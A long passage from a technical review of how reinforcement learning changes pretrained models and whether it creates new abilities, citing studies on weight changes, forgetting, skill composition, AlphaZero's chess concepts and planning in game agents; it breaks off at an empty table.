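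The share of changed weights can level off even if the weights keep moving. Suppose each step moves a weight by 0.000003, up or down at random. After 100 steps, it has typically moved 10 step lengths, enough to change the stored value of weights up to about 0.008. After 10,000 steps, it has typically moved 100 step lengths, enough for weights up to about 0.08. Training for 100 times as long therefore raises the limit only tenfold. If few weights in the network are larger than 0.08, the share of changed weights would slowly approach 100%, after which it couldn't reflect any further movement.

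### Why on-policy RL stays close to its starting policy

Many policies can solve the same task, and RL tends to find one whose outputs are close to the starting policy's. Shenfeld and colleagues call this principle RL's Razor. It applies to on-policy training, where the model learns from responses sampled from its current policy.

Suppose a model answers a question with the correct fraction 6% of the time, the equivalent decimal 2% of the time, and a wrong answer 92% of the time. If training reinforces correct answers in proportion to how often they appear, the model ends up giving the fraction 75% of the time and the decimal 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is then log(1/0.08), or 2.5, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Training the model to copy a teacher who always gives the correct decimal would also make it always right, but the divergence would be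 log(1/0.02), or 3.9.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the nearest perfect policy when rewards are binary and the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition, and real training can depart from this result. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, for example, RL made one answer format replace the others instead of preserving their relative proportions.

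The experiments support the general tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, without a KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks than the SFT models did.

They then tested which feature of RL was responsible. GRPO, unlike SFT, learns from the model's own responses and penalises wrong ones. An on-policy method that used only correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that penalised wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT, so the source of the responses explained the difference. SFT on data written by an RL-trained model preserved old abilities about as well as RL did. In a small image task where they could calculate the nearest perfect policy exactly, SFT towards that policy caused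 even less forgetting than RL.

On this account, RL preserves old abilities because its targets are close to what the model already does. Mukherjee and colleagues found a matching pattern in the weights. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of weights unchanged, while a preference method applied to unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference to GRPO, which left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

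Output distance only partly predicts forgetting. In the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained, KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets, or about 27% of the variation, and larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. Output distance may predict changes in mechanisms even less well. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a model whose outputs moved further under RL than under SFT, although its circuit changed less under RL.

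### Whether small steps add up

Zhu and colleagues prove their limit only for a single small step from the current policy. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the limit does not restrict the total distance the weights move over many steps.

For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so the total depends heavily on whether the steps point the same way. If each step alone gives a divergence of 0.0001, 1,000 steps in unrelated directions give about 0.1, while 1,000 steps in one direction would give 100. The formula becomes inaccurate well before 100, but a policy with a divergence anywhere near that large would hardly resemble the original.

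Individual steps in RL look nearly unrelated. In *Do We Need Adam?*, the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the running average of earlier ones was −0.007 in RL, compared with 0.997 in SFT. Yet the weights move almost in a straight line over a whole run, which makes possible the extrapolation by Cai and colleagues and a similar one in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026). *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds such paths both in base models without prior SFT and in fine-tuned models. The paths stay highly linear even at ten times the usual learning rate, which is high enough to damage performance.

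The two findings are compatible if each step contains a small constant part and a lot of noise. Suppose a twentieth of each step points in a fixed direction and the rest is random. After 100 steps, the constant part has moved the weights 5 step lengths and the noise has moved them about 10. After 10,000 steps, those distances are 500 and about 100. The constant part would therefore account for most of the movement in a long run, and the total distance would grow almost in proportion to the number of steps for as long as the direction held.

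The theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues limits the total distance if the tasks stay fixed. Training should then stop moving the policy once it solves them all, and the end point should be the nearest perfect policy. But developers who train for a long time keep changing the tasks, as Cursor did. Each new set of problems gives training a new target, and the nearest solution to the current policy may be far from the base model. The razor then keeps each stage's change as small as the new problems allow, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the base model over the whole run. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how the principle behaves at the scale of frontier models.

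### Many sets of weights can produce the same gain

When Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the changed weights, the results suggested that those weights were special. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) instead trained a random 1% of a model's weights, freezing the rest before RL began. With 20 random selections, nearly every model matched or beat ordinary training on mathematics or a sorting task. Pairs of selections shared about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance.

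Performance held up in most cases with only 0.05% of the weights, but fell sharply at 0.01%. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that the outputs respond noticeably to changes in only a few directions, about 44 in one of their models, and that each of these directions involves weights throughout the network. Any large enough random set of weights can then produce nearly the same change in outputs.

Restricted training collapsed more often, and it needed a learning rate 100 times higher when only 1% of the weights were trained. If 1% of the weights take steps 100 times as large, the sizes of the changes add up to the same total as in ordinary training, but the straight-line distance from the starting weights is ten times as great. A model can therefore end up further from its starting point when 99% of its weights stay fixed than when all of them change.

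These runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, on small models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. As with low-rank adapters, training a random 1% of the weights may not be enough for a model to learn what it would in a much longer run.

Wu, Li and colleagues found similar freedom in models whose developers had trained every weight. In pairs of RL-trained models with a common starting point, the two models' weight changes were almost orthogonal in nearly every layer, meaning their directions were unrelated. Averaging the two models lowered accuracy on school word problems, whereas averaging two SFT models raised it. The near-orthogonal changes are consistent with the overlap Zhu and colleagues measured, since two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

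Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that each run reinforces a different circuit. Their weight comparison doesn't establish this, because updates to two randomly chosen sets of weights that don't overlap are always orthogonal, even if both strengthen the same mechanism. If the circuits do differ, researchers could not assume that a mechanism they traced in one RL-trained model works the same way in another model with the same base.

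### When the size of a change misleads

Small weight changes can alter a mechanism if they act together. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.02. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1.3 in size, either positive or negative. If each weight then moves by 0.0003, only 1.5% of its size, in whichever direction raises the total for this input, the total rises by 1.2. This roughly doubles the total if it was positive and brings it close to zero if it was negative.

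A change of this kind could be enough to connect a new behaviour to an existing feature, such as the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied.

Large weight changes can also leave a mechanism intact. Zhu and colleagues' rotation changed a layer's value and output matrices throughout, yet the network computed exactly the same function. RL wouldn't produce such an exact rotation, but it can move the weights in directions that barely affect the outputs, and random movement in those directions may accumulate over a long run.

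Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well several measures of change in a small network predict forgetting. They trained the network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of outputs on the new task | 96% |
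| Total size of weight changes | 34% |
| Largest stretch in the weight change (spectral norm) | 58% |
| Change in internal activations | 52 to 55% |

The weights sometimes moved a long way without any forgetting, and the network sometimes forgot a lot after they moved only a little. Internal activations predicted forgetting no better than the best measure of the weights, so activations can also drift while an ability survives. KL divergence was the best predictor in the table, but it compares only outputs, so it can't show whether a mechanism has changed.

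## Whether prolonged training produces abilities the base model lacked

Prolonged reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a model to solve problems it had failed in every recorded attempt. This happens mostly when the problems are slightly too hard for the model and combine skills it learned in earlier training. On problems that pretraining covered well, longer RL mainly makes correct answers more frequent, and it often makes the model lose the ability to solve some other problems.

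### Eight stages with resets

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours. If the chips ran at 5 to 20% of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for RL, the training used roughly 2 to 7% of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens. The starting model had been distilled from R1's outputs, so it already reasoned at length. The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

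Training had eight stages. Near the end of the first, scores on held-out problems began to fall, and when the researchers continued without changes, the competitive programming score dropped sharply. They restored performance by making the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and clearing the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. They repeated this reset when scores later stalled or fell. Later stages also penalised responses that never ended, used more rollouts per problem and allowed longer answers.

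In *Scaling Up RL*, first-attempt scores rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure exaggerates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong tags and so scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On harder types of puzzle, including games, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the paper attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

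First-attempt scores can't show whether a model solves questions that its starting point never could. Wu and colleagues counted the questions solved before and after one unusually long run, and there too, the questions the model stopped solving outnumbered those it started solving.

### More attempts at each problem

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a later NVIDIA checkpoint whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps. It compared more of the same training, at 16 rollouts per problem, with fewer steps at 512 rollouts per problem.

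| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Hours on 64 GPUs | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at step 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Their explanation is that when an update raises the probability of the successes in a group of rollouts, it takes probability away from other outputs, including correct ones the group missed. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Larger groups also find rare successes more often. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 does 40% of the time.

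The improvement is statistically reliable but small. After about 140 hours of training each, the two methods differed by 0.33 percentage points over more than 10,000 test results. On some benchmarks, neither method improved results, and Liu and colleagues suspect that even 512 attempts were too few for the hardest problems. The training recipe therefore partly caused the plateau, but getting past the plateau added only one or two points.

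Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, got past a plateau without further training by combining the weight changes of two checkpoints from one run. The combined model scored 54.2% on AIME problems, against 50.8% for the best of the run's 19 measured checkpoints. That is only four more correct answers out of 120, but its average over nine benchmarks was also about two points higher than that of the stronger of the two checkpoints.

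### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. They describe the pass rate R on held-out problems as a function of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the curve's steepness, which determines how quickly the model makes the other half.

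Suppose a model's score starts at 0.30 and follows a curve with a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. The score reaches 0.455 at 4,000 hours, 0.548 at 8,000 and 0.607 at 40,000. Another tenfold increase, to 400,000 hours, adds only 0.003. Near the midpoint, such a curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, as in OpenAI's published graphs, so the ceiling is hard to detect from a short run.

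Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

At the study's default settings, even this run would have used less than 1% of the compute needed to pretrain the same model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V3. This estimate assumes that 7,400 steps generate at most 81 billion tokens, and it allows for the extra compute that generating text requires. With batches 2.5 times as large, which the study also tried, the figure would be just under 2%. A run that matched pretraining compute would be at least 50 times as large, and on the example curve the additional compute would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point.

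But the formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. If developers still see large gains at ratios near one, it is probably because they keep changing the tasks or the recipe, as Cursor did with the Composer models. A model's weights can also keep changing after its score flattens, because a model with a pass rate of 0.61 still fails often enough to produce nonzero advantages.

The ceiling depends partly on how the model is trained, so it doesn't measure what the base model contains. Computing the network's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base model and problems. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems or a length penalty, mostly changed how fast training approached the ceiling.

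### Amplified and rediscovered chess moves

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled every stage of training, which let them check what RL added. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move it played matched the solution. They also removed from the pretraining data every game that passed through any puzzle's starting position.

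They compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These mixed effects help explain why first-attempt accuracy kept rising in the larger models while pass@16 stayed nearly flat.

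The team also tested whether RL had only sharpened the fine-tuned model by raising its move probabilities to the same power at every position, much as Karan and Du did with whole responses. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best exponent after 750 steps was 1.35 and accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new policies. When each position had its own exponent, the median share rose to 49%.

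This counts against uniform sharpening but not against selection by reward. The KL formula favours correct responses whether or not they were already common, so it doesn't predict that every probability will be raised to the same power. A move with a probability of 4% is also not absent, since it appears in about half of all groups of 16 rollouts. One stage of ideal reweighting with β = 0.1 would raise its probability to 99.9%.

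A whole solution can still be much rarer than each of its moves. If a puzzle requires three moves in a row and the model makes each one with 4% probability, it finds the full solution about once in 16,000 attempts.

RL also made the models consider more alternatives in their written reasoning and propose better moves for both players, but they hardly looked further ahead. They still struggled to find lines of more than five moves.

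### Composing known functions

Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Their tasks use simple functions that transform strings. A model that knows f and g separately has to work out f(g(x)), and the reward depends only on the final string. Yuan and colleagues found that RL can teach this. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of these functions, likewise finds that adding RL after supervised fine-tuning substantially improves accuracy at several depths of nesting, including on combinations absent from both stages of training.

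Other experiments found that knowing separate skills was not enough for models to learn to combine them through RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train models on chains of three to five problems in finite-field arithmetic. This worked well if fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem in the chain. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

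These results make sense together if combining is itself a skill, and RL needs a few correct combinations to reinforce. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on strings transformed by four functions in a row stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to 50%.

Combined tasks help larger models as well. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, which were longer than any in training, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively.

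### Carrying an answer forward

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) examined why chains of problems are hard. They linked school word problems so that, for instance, a babysitter's earnings in the first determined the price of a wallet in the second. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. If it had been equally accurate on each problem in a chain, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains. It solved only 35.1%, about half as many, because the problems were linked.

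RL on single problems raised the score on two-problem chains to only 39.4%. A curriculum that began with single problems and lengthened the chains by one problem at a time, up to five, raised it to 58.5%. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains and from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains. Neither training only on the longest chains nor training on a random mixture of lengths with the same compute improved results on long chains.

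Motwani and colleagues report that the curriculum-trained model outperformed its starting model with up to 128 attempts per problem, and conclude that it had learned new ways to reason. This is better evidence of new abilities than first-attempt accuracy. However, the starting model already solved a few of the longest chains, so on average the curriculum strengthened a weak existing ability.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, traced which combinations of skills a model learns first. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations that other solutions can reuse. After RL, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had seen in training, and problems with new tree shapes. It mastered shallow, balanced trees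 before deep, lopsided ones. Solutions with most of the calculation in their later branches stayed fragile, even when they were no deeper than others.

We would expect this if the model were reusing smaller calculations, because we would not expect a model that had learned a separate procedure for each shape to handle new ones.

### Sudden success after 450 flat steps

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a striking case of a new ability. They turned a puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tape into a small programming language with new syntax, which no model could have learned in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each.

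Ordinary RL failed because every rollout received the same reward of zero. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. After this warm-up, they switched to a pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

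Very rare successes can be enough to learn from. Each step used 768 rollouts, so 450 steps produced about 346,000. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 350 of them would be correct programs.

A model's score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in its computation. In the formula from the Beam report, the log-odds of a behaviour with success rate π grow at a rate proportional to π(1−π). If the behaviour's advantage stays constant, going from 0.01% to 1% takes about 46 times as long as going from 1% to 99%. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, which shortens the early period when the score is nearly flat, but that period would still take up most of the time. Training could therefore be strengthening one rare method long before the average score visibly rises.

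The result is still hard to reconcile with strict sharpening. The starting model may have had a tiny chance of success, since 12,800 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 4,300 if the problems are equally hard. But sampling from it at a normal scale would not have revealed an ability to solve the whole family. The starting model had already had extensive post-training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a true base model lacks.

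What the models learned also transferred only partly to new problems. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models handled harder versions of the task and combinations of familiar features, though less well as the difficulty rose. They did much worse when a problem called for a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on mathematical problems that require a new strategy also stayed near zero in most settings.

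### How training loses solvable problems

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, by Nguyen and colleagues, gives the best-developed account of why coverage shrinks, attributing it to interference between problems. In comparisons between pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 fell more when the probability of correct solutions dropped more.

The losses fall mainly on problems that the base model seldom solves. When the model often solves a problem, training has plenty of successful rollouts to reinforce. On a difficult problem, most or all of the rollouts may repeat the model's most common wrong answer, leaving few or no correct ones to reinforce instead. Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all". Neither clipping nor the usual KL penalty prevented it.

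They prevented the shrinkage by training only on problems with a low success rate and reversing the direction of the usual KL penalty, so that it penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the base model gives. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@k at large k rose throughout training, while it fell under ordinary GRPO. Shrinking coverage is therefore a common but avoidable result of RL.

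### Room to improve

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reproduced both outcomes in one experiment. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran RL on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

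RL raised first-attempt accuracy on problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, but it never raised pass@128 on them, whatever problems it trained on. Pass@128 rose by up to 42% on longer problems when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce such gains.

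Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Yue and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and their base models could already solve most of the problems with enough attempts. Sun and colleagues chose a language that pretraining could not have covered. A shorter run on well-chosen new problems can therefore extend what a model can do, even though a long run on familiar ones can leave it narrower.

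Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data described a second kind of setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. This data included only the simplest problems. When it made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RL failed to carry the model's reasoning over to the new setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model needed a small amount of pretraining on the new setting, but that data didn't have to include anything like the final solutions.

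Results in chess are consistent with this. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used chess puzzles to train general language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with RL, and the models' accuracy soon levelled off. Fine-tuning on 1,000 explanations written by o3 did not remove the plateau, which the paper suggests arose because the models knew too little about chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on chess games, but these kept improving under RL.

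Among those chess models, the final pretraining loss predicted performance after RL very closely. For ten models with 20 million parameters, the estimated ceiling of the RL curve ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Scores after RL followed a similar pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. The training recipe affects the ceiling, as Khatri and colleagues found, but the base model also affects it.

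Shen and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For first-attempt accuracy, the best share for RL rose from about 20% of the total at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, which is a ratio of RL to pretraining compute of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The best share for RL may keep rising in larger models, but that doesn't imply that RL would add as many new solutions as pretraining does.

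### New abilities from old parts

The strongest of these experiments contradict the claim that RL only reweights whole solutions that one could already have sampled from the base model. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that pretrained mechanisms persist. A problem with 20 operations requires the same additions and subtractions as one with 10, and the trees in the arithmetic game contain calculations that the model performs in smaller puzzles. In both cases, a trained network could produce a new solution by running old mechanisms in a new order or for longer.

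RL also tends to fail where those parts are missing. In *Select and Improve*, it failed without examples of composition. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, it failed without the 1% of pretraining data, and the general language models apparently lacked enough chess knowledge for it to succeed. We would expect these failures if new abilities rely on inherited mechanisms. The rebuilding view can also explain them, because a model needs working parts to earn its first rewards, whatever later training does to those parts.

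The strong version of persistence is the most vulnerable, because it says that RL builds no important new computation. On the chained word problems, the model was much better after the curriculum at using one problem's answer in the next. Pretraining may have built a mechanism for this that RL made more reliable, or RL may have built a new one while the old arithmetic circuits kept working as before. Pass@k can't distinguish between these possibilities. The causal version could hold in either case, but the strong version would fail in the second.

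## What reinforcement learning builds from scratch

Networks that start from random weights and learn by reinforcement learning (RL), without human examples, develop elaborate internal mechanisms. Chess networks trained this way come to represent many human chess concepts, and some networks form plans dozens of steps long. Because these networks have no pretraining, they are the extreme case of high RL compute relative to pretraining compute. They show that RL can build computation that earlier training didn't supply, but they are much weaker evidence that RL would replace computation that already works. The chess networks also learned from a far richer signal than a pass/fail reward.

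### Search as the teacher

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi without any human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and a value v, the expected result of the game. Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which tries continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. In training it runs 800 of these simulations per move and spends most of them on moves that keep doing well. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.

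The network then learns to imitate the search by minimising

L = −Σ π log p + value error + regularisation

The value error compares v with the actual result of the game. If the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 0.1 and the search gives it 0.6, the first term raises the move's score in proportion to the difference, 0.5. It also lowers the scores of moves to which the search gave a lower probability than the network did. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) followed this loop for a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. Every 1,000 steps, the self-play games switched to a newer copy of the network.

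AlphaZero trains only its value estimate directly on game outcomes. Its move probabilities get a separate target for every legal move in every position, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the network's probabilities, so the search tries moves it would otherwise overlook. If one of them leads to a good position, its probability can rise at the next update. GRPO can't reinforce a new move this way until the policy samples a complete success. AlphaZero therefore shows what RL can build with strong training targets at every move, which RL on language models usually lacks.

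### When chess concepts become readable

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero's network represents the concepts that human players use. They took many of these from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for things like king safety and threats, and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value c from the activations z of one layer:

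ĉ = w · z + b

A layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the probe's weights, w, made it use only a few of them. Most probes were trained on 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others. The score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Repeating this for every layer and many checkpoints showed when each concept became readable and in which layers.

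McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give the fullest timeline in the first version of the paper:

| Training steps | Change in the network or its play |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The value comes to depend on material, the worth of the pieces on the board |
| about 32,000 | Many concepts become much more readable, and king safety and mobility begin to affect the value |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
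| 64,000 | Stockfish's overall score is readable with r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| 128,000 | The readability of many concepts levels off, and the pieces' relative values are close to those in textbooks |

A second run from different random weights produced nearly the same results. The runs differed more in which moves they favored. After the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of their probability to the Berlin Defence. The other two gave it less than 8% and favored a different reply, which chess theorists consider about equally good. The game itself seems to determine which concepts are useful, but some choices between equally good moves seem to depend on chance.

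McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show only correlation, not that the network uses a concept. But probes on the raw input or on a random network mostly did badly, so it is training that lets probes read concepts from the trained network.

If RL from scratch tends to arrive at human-like concepts, then finding such concepts in a heavily trained language model doesn't prove that it inherited them from pretraining. Matching directions are better evidence, because a feature that RL had rebuilt independently would be unlikely to point the same way as the old one. Ward and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.74 between a base model's backtracking direction and its descendant's, which suggests inheritance.

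### Ideas outside human play

AlphaZero also plays in ways that strong human players do not. To look for the knowledge behind this, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without naming them in advance. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in a position and compared it with lines that the search considered and rejected. A concept is then a direction v in the network's activations that is at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one at every step t:

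minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries keeps the concept simple. The inequality was reversed for concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

They kept a direction only if another network learned faster from examples of it, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. To see where such information might lie, they fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered. In two late layers, positions from AlphaZero's games covered more directions than positions from grandmasters' games, although AlphaZero's covered fewer when the raw positions were compared.

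In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at an exposed king. Most players would capture on the king's side and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues then showed examples of the concepts to four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions. Afterwards, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often in positions where the same concepts applied. Four players is a small sample, but the concepts were at least coherent enough for people to learn from examples.

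The new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break traditional rules of thumb. Under the selection view, a similar change in a language model could count as a new use of pretrained mechanisms. But AlphaZero started with no pretrained mechanisms, so RL built both the familiar concepts and the unfamiliar combinations. Play that no human would produce is therefore poor evidence about whether a network's components are new.

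### Looking ahead within one pass

AlphaZero's search looks ahead explicitly, but its network chooses a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a network can look ahead without the search. They switched off the search in Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

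The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each position slightly to change the best move while hardly affecting the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original to test how much Leela's choice of move depended on that square.

The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the puzzle's first move, its third move or the alteration, replacing the activations of the most influential one in each position lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

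One attention head often carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. Deleting that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information about the future move's consequences lowered the log-odds by that much in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe could also predict where the future move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

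This is causal evidence of a sophisticated mechanism, but it comes from hard positions that Jenner and colleagues chose because they were likely to involve look-ahead. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this varies a lot with the position.

Leela is also a less direct example of RL than it seems, because the version Jenner and colleagues studied learned by supervised training on searches by an earlier model. Its look-ahead came from imitating a search, which is closer to distillation than to learning from outcomes. AlphaZero's network also learns to imitate searches, and McGrath and colleagues could decode from it whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Neither network shows that rewards for winning would be enough to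 produce look-ahead.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and finds that learned preferences can override the look-ahead while it is still running. A mechanism can therefore still work but no longer determine what the network does. A researcher who found an old reasoning circuit intact after heavy RL would still have to check whether it determined the answer.

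### Planning from reward alone

Better evidence about learning from reward comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent moves boxes onto targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by model-free RL, so they had no built-in model of the game and no search to imitate.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 250 million moves. Its recurrent network updates an internal state three times before each move. They then trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of what the agent will do for the rest of the level. The maps usually traced connected routes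 from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving.

To test whether these maps control behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added a direction that pointed towards that route. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route, with results for random directions in brackets.

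| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes a box the long way |
|---|---|---|
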